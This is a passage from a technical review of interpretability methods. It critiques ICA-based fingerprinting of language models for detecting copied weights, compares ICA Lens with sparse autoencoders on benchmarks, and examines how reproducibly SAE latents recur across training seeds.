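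They measured overlap by intersection over union, the number of neurons in both groups divided by the number in either, and accepted anything above 0.2. This is a loose criterion, since two groups of 60 neurons reach 0.2 with 20 in common. Even so, the counts over all templates and text types fell from 2,716 in GPT-2 to 648 in Qwen and 19 in ChatGLM3. The researchers suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, making ten components too few. Components fitted to a single short text may also be unreliable.

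Switching off certain functional networks, which typically made up less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impaired performance. This links those neurons to the model's behavior, but the study didn't compare functional networks between models.

### How the fingerprint works

Largely the same group made that comparison a year later, for a different purpose. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, wanted to detect whether a developer had copied another company's model and disguised it. Their Functional Network Fingerprint (FNF) works as follows:

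1. Run ten texts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through both models and record the output of a transformer block.
2. Use CanICA to fit 64 components to each model separately, combining the ten texts.
3. Keep only the neurons with the largest values in each component. These neurons form its mask.
4. Average the activations of each mask's neurons at every token. This gives each component a time course, a series with one value per token.
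5. For every pair of components, one from each model, calculate the Spearman correlation between their time courses in each text. This is a correlation between ranks, so it measures whether the two series rise and fall together.
6. Average each pair's correlation over the ten texts and report the largest average.

With 64 components per model there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and the score is

max over i and j of (1/10) Σₙ ρᵢⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾

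where ρᵢⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the correlation between component i of one model and component j of the other in text n. This is post-hoc matching, without noise weights.

The paper is somewhat unclear about which axis ICA works along. The text describes components that are independent over neurons, but the equations whiten the data over tokens, and the matrix dimensions in the final equation are incompatible. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025), which also uses CanICA on language models, puts the functional networks in the source matrix, as spatial ICA requires.

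### Scores for related and unrelated models

Liu and colleagues compared FNF with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which an earlier fingerprinting method used. Let X and Y be two centered tables of activations with the same inputs as rows. In its linear form,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA equals 1 when the two tables differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

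| Models | Relation | FNF | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B and its chat version | fine-tuned | 0.949 | 0.988 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Vicuna | same base model | 0.596 | 0.740 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma | same base model | 0.833 | 0.970 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | copied and enlarged | 0.574 | 0.323 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | same family | 0.537 | 0.799 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat and Amber | trained from scratch | 0.302 | 0.367 |
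| LLaMA2-7B-chat and OpenLLaMA-7B | trained from scratch | 0.206 | 0.416 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B | different families | 0.377 | 0.794 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | different families | 0.256 | 0.857 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and ChatGLM3-6B | different families | 0.173 | 0.684 |

The Qwen rows refer to the versions trained to follow instructions. Amber and OpenLLaMA have the same architecture as LLaMA2, but their developers trained them on different data.

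FNF is good at detecting shared weights. In the main tests, every pair with shared weights scored at least 0.50, and every pair from different families, including LLaMA2 with Amber or OpenLLaMA, scored at most 0.377. CKA did not separate the two groups, and it scored the unrelated ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B at 0.907, far higher than it scored Mistral and the enlarged copy of Mistral.

Models from the same family can have a low FNF score. ChatGLM2-6B and GLM4-9B, for example, scored only 0.290. Liu and colleagues point out that GLM4 differs from ChatGLM2 in architecture and training methods.

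CKA fails as a fingerprint when it is high for unrelated models, but the similarity may be real, because separately trained networks can have similar geometry, as in Case 2. Dhimoila and colleagues point out that CKA doesn't identify which features two systems share. Some of the similarity may be an artifact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA is positive even for independent data, and that this baseline rises with the ratio of width to sample size. For independent Gaussian activations with equal variance in all d directions, linear CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d), so two unrelated networks of width 4,096 would score about 0.5 on 4,096 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their baseline will be different.

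FNF also varies in ways that the models' history doesn't explain. Vicuna had only 370 million tokens of further training and Llemma had 700 billion, yet Vicuna scored lower than Llemma when each was compared with LLaMA2-7B-chat. Another WikiText-2 test of LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma gave an FNF of 0.872 instead of 0.833. Some of this variation could come from unstable ICA fits.

### The largest of 4,096 correlations

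The best of many matches looks good even if none is real. Suppose the two models' time courses are unrelated, and each text contains T tokens whose values are independent of each other. A single Spearman correlation then has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(T − 1), and averaging over ten texts reduces this to 1/√(10(T − 1)). If the 4,096 averages were independent and roughly Gaussian, the largest would typically be about 3.6 standard deviations above zero.

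With 200 tokens per text, that gives a score of 0.08. But neighboring tokens share most of their context, and some components may drift slowly through a text, so 200 tokens can provide much less evidence than 200 independent ones would. The expected maximum is 0.26 if they are equivalent to 20 independent tokens, and 0.38 if they are equivalent to ten. The scores between unrelated models, from 0.173 to 0.377, could therefore be due to chance. Each component takes part in 64 of the real pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, which lowers the maximum somewhat.

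The same problem affects short texts. LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma scored only 0.435 on SST-2, whose texts contain about ten tokens each. With ten such texts, the expected maximum for unrelated time courses would be about 0.38, so these related models barely exceeded it.

The score can also rise with the number of components. For Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B, it was 0.197 with ten components per model and 0.377 with 64. Searching over more components would raise the score somewhat, but changing their number also changes the components themselves. ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3, which are related, scored 0.320 with ten components, less than the unrelated Qwen and LLaMA models scored with 64. A cutoff chosen for one number of components may therefore fail for another.

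The same search inflates the scores of related and unrelated pairs alike, so these biases matter less for a fingerprint than for interpreting 0.302 as evidence that LLaMA2 and Amber share a feature.

### A null comparison for the maximum

Gröger and colleagues describe a correction for scores chosen by taking a maximum. They shuffle the order of one model's inputs, so that its rows of activations no longer correspond to the other model's, and repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the maximum. Doing this many times gives the distribution of the maximum when the models' activations are unrelated. If none of 200 shuffles produces a score as high as the observed one, the p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

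They also rescale the score. If S is the observed maximum and τ is the level that only 5% of shuffled maxima exceed, the calibrated score is (S − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if S is below τ. If τ were 0.26, Amber's 0.302 would become 0.06, OpenLLaMA's 0.206 would become zero, and the 0.949 for LLaMA2-7B and its chat version would become 0.93. Calibration can change conclusions. When Gröger and colleagues compared vision models with language models, it lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same kind of null and applies each shuffle to every layer of the second model before taking the maximum.

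Shuffling individual tokens would be a mistake for FNF because it would destroy the dependence between neighboring tokens and make chance matches look rarer than they are. Gröger and colleagues warn that dependent samples need shuffles that preserve their structure. One suitable null would pair text 1 in the first model with text 2 in the second, and so on for all ten texts, trimming each pair to the same length. Every component would need the same pairing.

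This null preserves any effect of position, because every text still starts at its first token. If a component in each model rises from the beginning of a text to the end, the two will still match after the texts are rearranged. A score above this null would therefore point to shared responses to content. To also count shared responses to position, a researcher could shift one model's time courses by a random number of tokens, wrapping the end around to the beginning.

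Even a significant maximum establishes only one matching pair of components. To learn how many components two models share, a researcher could pair the components using some texts and measure how well each pair matches on others, as de Varda and colleagues did for neurons.

### Few shared components or a poor measure of them

One explanation for the low scores is that separately trained models share few functional networks. Liu and colleagues favor this explanation and compare different model families to different biological species. All six pairs from different families scored low, which is consistent with it. As a check on whether the sample was too small, using 100 texts instead of ten changed the score for ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 only from 0.580 to 0.578. But these two models are related, and more text could matter more for unrelated models, whose scores may be largely due to chance.

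Liu and colleagues also applied LLaMA2-7B-chat's masks to the same neuron positions in other models. The average correlation was between 0.32 and 0.89 for models with the same base model, but 0.005 for OpenLLaMA and −0.001 for Amber. Averaging over all 64 masks avoids the bias of taking a maximum, but the test provides little evidence about shared features. Neuron positions are arbitrary, so near-zero averages would be likely even if the networks shared every feature.

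The other explanation is that FNF misses components that the models share. Averaging a mask's neurons discards the size and sign of their weights, which ICA needs to separate the sources. In the toy networks from the first section, an average can use neuron 1, neuron 2 or both, and the highest correlation between any average in network A and any in network B is 0.50. The average of both neurons in A is uncorrelated with the average of both in B. Yet the correct unmixing weights recover s₁ and s₂ perfectly from either network.

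Averaging can also hide individual neurons that match. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compares five GPT-2 models with different network seeds on 100 million tokens and finds that 1–5% of neurons consistently activate on the same inputs. Suppose masks in two models each contain 20 neurons of equal variance, with one perfectly matched pair across the models and no other correlations among the neurons. The two masks' averages then have a correlation of 1/20. This is an extreme case, since ICA selects neurons that tend to activate together.

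Spatial ICA and the masks both depend on the neuron axes. A direction that involves a few neurons in one model may be spread over hundreds in another. Liu and colleagues showed that FNF is robust to reordering the neurons, with scores above 0.997. A rotation could change which neurons pass the cutoff, but they didn't report testing one.

Differences in tokenization could lower the scores too. The formulas assume that both models divide a text into the same number of tokens, and the paper gives no procedure for aligning the tokens when the numbers differ.

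The comparisons within the Qwen family complicate the first explanation. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.537 with the 3B model and 0.465 with the 1.5B model. Liu and colleagues treat these models as having a common origin but don't show that any of them inherited weights from another. If the developers trained each size from scratch on similar data, the scores would be evidence that separate training can produce some of the same components.

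A strong match may have little to do with meaning. LLaMA2-7B-chat and Llemma scored 0.743 on sequences of random tokens, so at least some of their matching components probably depend on token identity or position.

FNF therefore gives good evidence about where a model came from, but weak evidence about how many features separately trained models share. A more direct test of sharing would be to fit AVICA to models with the same tokenizer and predict a left-out model's activations on new texts, as suggested in Case 1.

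## Case 5: ICA against sparse autoencoders within one model

Direct comparisons of ICA and SAEs come from single models, where no features need matching. They matter here because matching components across networks is of little use if the components mean nothing in either network. In a 2023 comparison, SAEs beat ICA in the early layers of a small language model. In 2026, *ICA Lens* fitted ICA more carefully and found it competitive with much larger SAEs on some tests.

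### The 2023 baseline

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, studied Pythia-70M, a model with six layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They trained SAEs with 1,024 latents and compared 150 of these per layer with 150 ICA components, PCA components, neurons and random directions. Language models scored how easy each feature was to explain:

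1. GPT-4 read five text fragments on which the feature was highly active and wrote an explanation.
2. GPT-3.5 used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on every token of ten other fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
3. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

These scores were modest even for SAEs. The first five latents in layer 1 scored between −0.11 and 0.57, and one that responded to words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. On average, SAE latents scored well above ICA components in the early layers, but the two were comparable in layer 4, and SAEs had almost no advantage in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues published the averages only as a plot. ICA did best among the alternatives to SAEs, and they attribute this to its search for non-Gaussian directions. Features with higher kurtosis tended to have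 higher scores, but the correlation was weak (0.24 in the paper's text, 0.15 in its table).

SAEs have an advantage in this test because a latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, whereas an ICA component has some value on every token. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers kept only the largest ICA scores on each token, matching the number of latents typically active in an SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap.

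The scoring method may also have helped ICA. In an earlier post, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023), Cunningham found that SAE latents in one layer scored higher than neurons on the high-activation fragments and on the random fragments separately, but not on the two combined. This happened because some neurons stay active throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. An explanation like "numeric values" separates that passage from random text, which raises the combined correlation even if the explanation predicts nothing about individual tokens. ICA components that respond to whole passages would benefit in the same way.

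Because ICA converged slowly, Cunningham and colleagues fitted it on about 4 million residual-stream activations, while they trained the SAEs on between 5 and 50 million. In a comment on the announcement post, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* (2023), one of the researchers explained that they had found no working GPU version of ICA and had used scikit-learn's implementation. The researcher thought more data might improve the ICA baseline, but doubted it could help much because ICA can't learn an overcomplete dictionary.

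Liu and Han consider this baseline inadequate. They argue that an unoptimized ICA program is slow on language-model activations, fails to converge in many layers and may return few usable components. They also object that earlier evaluations didn't test ICA systematically through human annotation or practical tasks. But their evidence about convergence comes from GPT-2 Small, and they didn't repeat the Pythia experiment. A better fit could plausibly have changed the 2023 result, but nobody has shown that it would have.

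### How ICA Lens fits a layer

FastICA, the algorithm behind both studies, starts from centered and whitened activations z. It gives each component a direction w of length one, so the component's score on a token is wᵀz. It then repeats this update for all components at once:

w ← mean[z tanh(wᵀz)] − mean[1 − tanh²(wᵀz)] w

After each update, the algorithm makes the directions orthogonal again, and it stops when they stop changing. Tanh is the derivative of log cosh, one of the more robust alternatives to kurtosis. Liu and Han describe the goal as maximizing the average log cosh of the scores. This goal fits only short-tailed components, because heavy tails make the average smaller than a Gaussian's, but the update can find both short-tailed and heavy-tailed components.

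Liu and Han ran each model on documents of up to 1,024 tokens and recorded the residual stream at one million randomly chosen positions per layer. They made three changes to the standard method.

The first is row normalization, which scales each vector to length one (see Case 3). Suppose one vector in a thousand is 100 times as long as the others. That vector contributes 91% of the total squared length before normalization and 0.1% afterwards. Real activations can be even more uneven. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that such outliers can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance on its first principal component.

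The second change is the looser stopping rule from Case 3, which requires only 95% of the components to have settled. ICA Lens uses it only if a layer fails the standard rule, which a single oscillating component can cause. In a 768-component fit, about 38 components may still be moving under the looser rule. The program keeps them but marks them as unstable.

Finally, if a layer fails both rules, the program halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16. A layer of GPT-2 Small would go from 768 components to 384, then 192. Many layers in the three models that Liu and Han studied kept their full width, while others needed fewer components.

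The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers converged with different amounts of data.

| Rows | Raw, strict rule | Raw, 95% rule | Normalized, strict rule | Normalized, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

With one million rows, the first two changes also reduced the total number of iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. With 100,000 rows, however, normalization did not change the number of accepted layers under either rule.

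Convergence is also a weak test of quality. ICA converged for nine layers when fitted to only 1,000 normalized rows, although a rotation of 768 components has 294,528 free angles. A fit to so little data would probably find many accidental patterns. Liu and Han don't report repeated runs like those on word embeddings in Case 3, so it is unclear how many components would recur from another random start, even with a million rows.

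### Kurtosis of components and latents

Liu and Han applied the method to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. In all three models, ICA directions had much higher excess kurtosis than random directions, which were close to Gaussian. SAE decoder directions fell in between. Liu and Han list 50 sampled components per model, with a median excess kurtosis of 23.5 for GPT-2, 17 for Gemma and 22 for Qwen. As with the word embeddings, these tails are far heavier than AVICA assumes.

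High kurtosis is mostly a check that the algorithm worked, since ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The comparison with SAEs is also uneven, because it uses different kinds of direction for the two methods. An ICA component has a reading direction, used to calculate its score from the activations, and a writing direction, which is its column of the mixing matrix. In toy network A, the writing direction for s₁ is (2, 2), but the reading direction is (−0.25, 0.75), because s₁ equals −0.25 times neuron 1 plus 0.75 times neuron 2.

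Liu and Han measured kurtosis along the directions ICA uses to read its components, but for the SAEs they used the decoder directions, which write the reconstruction. An SAE reads a latent through its encoder and sets weak responses to zero, so the latent's own activation can have far heavier tails than a projection onto its decoder direction. For example, a latent that fires with constant strength on one token in a thousand has an excess kurtosis of about 995. The result therefore doesn't show that ICA components are more non-Gaussian than SAE latents.

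### Labels from human annotators

To see whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han drew 50 stable ones at random from each model. An expert examined texts that strongly activated each component, proposed a label and tested it on new sentences. Since a component's positive and negative sides can respond to different things, the expert labeled only the side with the strongest activation.

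| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The sentence tests support these labels better than a glance at the strongest examples would. A GPT-2 component labeled "after" scored −22.7 on that word in "The puppy ran after the ball", but 1.5 when "through" replaced it. Another component, labeled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about fighting a dragon and 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving before dinner.

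A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels on new pairs of sentences and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. This expert could see the original labels, so the two judgments aren't independent. More importantly, the annotators didn't label SAE latents or random directions using the same procedure. The audit gives good evidence that most stable ICA components have a describable pattern, but no evidence that they are easier to interpret than SAE latents.

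### Predicting a class from a few features

Liu and Han also ran two tests from SAEBench, a widely used collection of SAE benchmarks. One, sparse probing, measures how much information about a class a few features contain. To detect news articles in the category "World", for instance, the test averages each feature over an article's tokens and selects the k features that best separate "World" from other articles. It then trains a linear classifier on those k features and measures its accuracy on new articles. ICA components have positive and negative scores, so Liu and Han split each component into two features, one for each sign.

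ICA was competitive with public SAEs on all three models in tests on eight datasets and two layers per model. It consistently beat PCA and ITDA, another method that builds a dictionary without training an SAE. Liu and Han plot these results as curves and give no table of scores.

The public SAEs had far more features to choose from than ICA did. The one for Gemma has about 16,000 latents, while Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream allows at most 2,304 ICA components, or 4,608 features after the split. For a comparison closer in size, Liu and Han tested Matryoshka SAEs, whose early latents form smaller dictionaries that work on their own. These smaller dictionaries scored below ICA, but the test covered only one layer of Gemma.

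ICA also needs less data. Liu and Han used one million activations per layer, whereas the public Gemma SAEs each needed between 4 and 16 billion training tokens.

But the two methods received different inputs: ICA was run on normalized activations, and SAEs might also improve if outliers were handled better. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on activations with the first principal component removed, then added it back to the reconstruction. In models with massive activations, these SAEs disrupted the model's behavior up to 44% less than ordinary SAEs with the same number of active latents. A fairer comparison would train SAEs of the same size as ICA on the same normalized activations.

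### Removing features from the activations

The other SAEBench test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measures whether removing a few features affects one class but not the others. It trains a linear classifier for each class, sets the N features most associated with one class to zero and rebuilds the activations. The score is the damage to the intended classifier minus the damage to the others.

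ICA scored higher than the public SAEs when N was small or medium. At N = 500, the SAEs matched or outscored it. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. If a GPT-2 layer has all 768 ICA components, the split produces 1,536 features, so removing 500 takes away almost a third of them, compared with 3% of a dictionary of 16,000 latents.

This reversal is a poor basis for ranking the methods, because the benchmark is unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran each SAEBench test five times on the same Gemma SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The last column of the table shows how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be due to the seed.

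| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

At N = 50, in the range where ICA does best, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. Liu and Han averaged over two layers, which would reduce the smallest reliable difference to about 0.06 if the noise in the layers is independent.

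TPP also has problems that averaging can't solve. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, then checked whether SAEs that recovered those features more accurately got higher benchmark scores. At N = 10, the correlation between TPP and the accuracy of the decoder directions was −0.03. At N = 500 it was 0.60, but TPP's correlation with how accurately the latents fired was −0.49. On real activations, TPP scores at N = 50 and above fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using the test. Liu and Han, who cite this audit, treat TPP as one diagnostic among several.

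Sparse probing did better. Its correlation with the accuracy of the decoder directions was between 0.49 and 0.76 when the target was a single feature that the SAE had room to learn. But it saturates. At k = 16, almost every trained SAE reached over 99% accuracy on these targets, even though the average cosine between their decoder directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. ICA and SAEs could therefore get similar probing scores even if one recovered the true features more accurately. Chanin tested only SAEs, so we don't know how well either benchmark ranks an ICA fit against an SAE.

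### Moderate overlap with SAE latents

Liu and Han compared each ICA component's writing direction with every decoder direction in a public SAE for the same layer, and recorded the highest absolute cosine. They list the lowest, median and highest cases among the sampled components:

| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
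| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

For comparison, a random direction's best match among 30,000 others in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have an absolute cosine of about 0.15. For 16,000 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, it would be about 0.09. The median matches are therefore well above chance, but the lowest matches are not.

An ICA component and its nearest SAE latent can match well in behavior even when the cosine between their directions is moderate. GPT-2's median case, the "after" component, has a cosine of 0.44 with its nearest SAE latent, but that latent was the most active in the dictionary on the text that activated the component most. One possible reason for the modest cosine is that an ICA writing direction equals the covariance between the component's score and the activations, so it can include anything that tends to occur with the word "after". An SAE can assign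 some of that to other latents.

The nearest latent was inactive on the corresponding text in the three lowest cases and ranked 14th, 3rd and 3rd in the three highest. One text per component is very little evidence, though. Correlating each component with its nearest latent over many tokens would show much more clearly whether they respond to the same things.

The two methods also produced different activation patterns on a sentence about a visit to a bank. Most of the strongest SAE latents peaked at a single token or a short phrase. Several ICA components varied more gradually, and some remained active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Liu and Han therefore see the methods as complementary, with SAEs marking specific events and ICA following broader context.

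Part of this contrast comes from the sparsity of SAE activations, and it has exceptions. Cunningham and colleagues found SAE latents for whole contexts, such as medical or German text, and 54 of the 150 ICA components in the audit responded mainly to particular words.

The overlap also showed that some labels are unreliable. A Gemma component labeled "female-centered narrative" had a cosine of 0.73 with an SAE latent that a public database described as "positive affirmations and encouragement". In a sentence about someone who loves books, travel and beauty, the latent's activation was 99.5 when the subject was "she" and 77 when it was "he", which fits the ICA label better than the public one. If errors like this are common, matching features across models by their written labels would be risky.

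### From one model to several

ICA Lens makes it practical to extract interpretable components from one layer at a time, but it doesn't test whether a component recurs in another network. In *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, the model card for the released Gemma fit, Liu and Han note that a component's number identifies it only within one layer and one fit. The three models also divide text into different tokens, so their scores can't be correlated token by token.

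Barez and colleagues consider it still an open question whether ICA is just a simple baseline for SAEs or has much more potential. A good next test for cross-model matching would be to apply the ICA Lens procedure to copies of a model trained with different network seeds and check each matched pair of components on new texts. Nelson and colleagues compared two such copies, but scored only whole activation vectors.

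Such a test should report word detectors separately. Two networks with the same tokenizer receive the same token at every position, so both could contain an "after" component just because both can identify the current word. Matches among components that depend on context would be stronger evidence that the networks process text in similar ways.

AVICA could have the same convergence problems as FastICA, because it starts from ConcatICA, which includes an ordinary ICA fit. It also needs the same number of components from every network, so if one network's layer can support only 384, the others would have to drop to 384 as well. Row normalization may help the fit converge, but it can spoil a linear match between networks (see Case 3).

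## Case 6: separately trained sparse autoencoders matched afterwards

To compare two networks with SAEs, researchers usually train an SAE on each one and match the latents afterwards. If a latent has no match, either the other network lacks the feature or the other SAE failed to find it. The second explanation is often plausible, because even two SAEs trained on the same network can share less than half of their latents.

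### Different SAE seeds on one network

In the experiment described in the first section, Paulo and Belrose (2025 preprint; ICLR 2026) trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M and found that they shared only 42% of their latents. Two latents matched if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The cutoff is a choice, but the similarities form two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of nearly unrelated pairs.

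With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was only 30%. The network and the training text also differed from the Pythia experiment, so dictionary size may not explain the whole drop. Paulo and Belrose therefore varied the SAE's settings one at a time:

- Larger dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- ReLU and gated SAEs, which penalize the size of the activations, overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

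Earlier studies had found that over 90% of latents recurred across SAE seeds on GPT-2, but they used smaller ReLU SAEs.

Training more SAEs still leaves many latents unmatched. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched with each other SAE, only about 1% would have no match in all eight. Some latents must therefore be much harder to reproduce than others.

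Latents found by more SAEs had better explanations on average, but many that appeared in only one SAE also scored well, so a single SAE probably misses a number of interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to the many local optima of the SAE loss, and suggest that the abrupt cutoff in TopK makes it worse.

### An average similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers can measure consistency routinely and improve it through the choice of SAE. They borrow a measure from ICA research, the mean correlation coefficient. For two dictionaries of n latents with decoder directions aᵢ and bⱼ of length one, it is

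MCC = max over π of (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)|

where π is a one-to-one matching. Despite its name, this version averages the cosines between directions, not the correlations between activations. It equals 1 when the dictionaries differ only in the order and sign of their directions.

TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents had an average similarity of about 0.80 on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. This is compatible with the 42% overlap, which is the share of latents that pass a cutoff. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass at 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and a different part of the network, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

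Matched pairs were much more similar among common latents than among rare ones, with a mean similarity of 0.96 in the most frequent group and 0.51 in the rarest. Pairs with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated how closely the explanations of paired latents agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rating rose from 1.7 for pairs with the least similar directions to 8.3 for those with the most similar.

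Song and colleagues support their case with a theorem on sparse dictionaries. It assumes that every activation vector combines at most k directions, that no two such combinations give the same vector, and that the SAE reconstructs the data perfectly. With suitable data, the dictionary is then unique up to order and scale, even if it is overcomplete. But the theorem uses k × C(n, k)² vectors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from n. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³ vectors, so the guarantee has little bearing on SAEs trained on real networks.

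Their simulations show that inconsistency can also come from having too many latents. When an SAE had 160 latents for 80 true features, the 80 latents that best matched those features had an average similarity to them of 0.95, but two such SAEs scored only 0.77 against each other. The spare latents can end up different in each run. With 80 latents for 800 features, the two scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60, because each SAE had to leave out most of the features.

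### Reappearance across 96 SAEs

Estimating how reliably a particular latent recurs requires more than two SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trains 96 TopK SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, it counts how many of the other 95 contain a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to that latent's is at least 0.7. It calls a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs contain such a match and unstable if at most 5% do.

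On average, a latent reappeared about 75% of the time. This is well above 42%, but the criterion is looser because it ignores the encoder. The researchers also compared different types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents. One type, JumpReLU, learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
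| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable here, as in Paulo and Belrose's tests, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with a similar number of active latents. Song and colleagues instead found TopK SAEs more stable than ReLU SAEs. Many latents in their ReLU SAEs rarely fired and matched poorly, which lowered the average. Neither type seems to be more stable in every setup.

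Explanations of unstable latents often described spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro", while those of stable latents more often described phrases, such as "so as to". Removing unstable latents had little effect on the reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to offset their lower firing rate. A low overlap may therefore overstate how much of the network's activity two SAEs describe differently.

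With more training, the unstable share leveled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, yet automatic explanations could still score highly. Stable latents tend to have better explanations, but a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee that a latent will recur.

### A stable subspace with unstable latents

Two SAEs can span the same subspace with different latents. Suppose one SAE has three latents in a plane, pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. Any point in the plane is a combination of at most two of them with positive weights. Another SAE might have latents at 60°, 180° and 300° and reconstruct the same points just as well. The highest cosine between latents from the two SAEs is 0.5, so none match at a cutoff of 0.7, although both sets span the same plane.

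If most data points lay along three particular directions, sparsity would favor latents along those directions, because each point would then need only one latent. The ambiguity arises when the data have no such directions. The shared spaces in Case 2 are ambiguous in the same way, because their axes can be rotated without changing the fit.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* shows this in a simulation with 100 features in 32 dimensions. The first 80 features pointed in general directions, and SAEs recovered them almost every time. The other 20 lay in one plane, and their latents reappeared only about 25% of the time.

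In GPT-2, the leading directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for those latents only slightly better than for another SAE's unstable latents. A classifier trained to recognize one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked about equally well on another SAE. But the region these latents occupy is large, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of a typical direction's squared length, so some of the overlap is unavoidable. The researchers say they haven't shown that this mechanism explains every unstable latent.

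### Crowded latents recur more often

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that latents with many close neighbors tended to be more stable. They had expected the opposite, as one might if ambiguity within a subspace were the main cause of instability. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds, and measured crowding as a latent's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE.

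Crowding predicted whether a latent would match in both other SAEs (stable) or in neither (unstable) with an AUROC of 0.816, which is the probability that a randomly chosen stable latent is more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one. Firing frequency had an AUROC of only 0.610, and a predictor combining six statistics from a single SAE reached 0.869. On larger Pythia models, this combined predictor worked almost as well as predictors trained on those models. It worked somewhat less well on GPT-2.

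A crowded region contains more directions that a latent could match, so Lim and colleagues checked whether the matches were real. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, whereas a latent's second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. In the most crowded tenth of latents, the correlation between matched latents was higher, at 0.95. The second SAE had evidently found the same latents rather than other directions in the same subspace.

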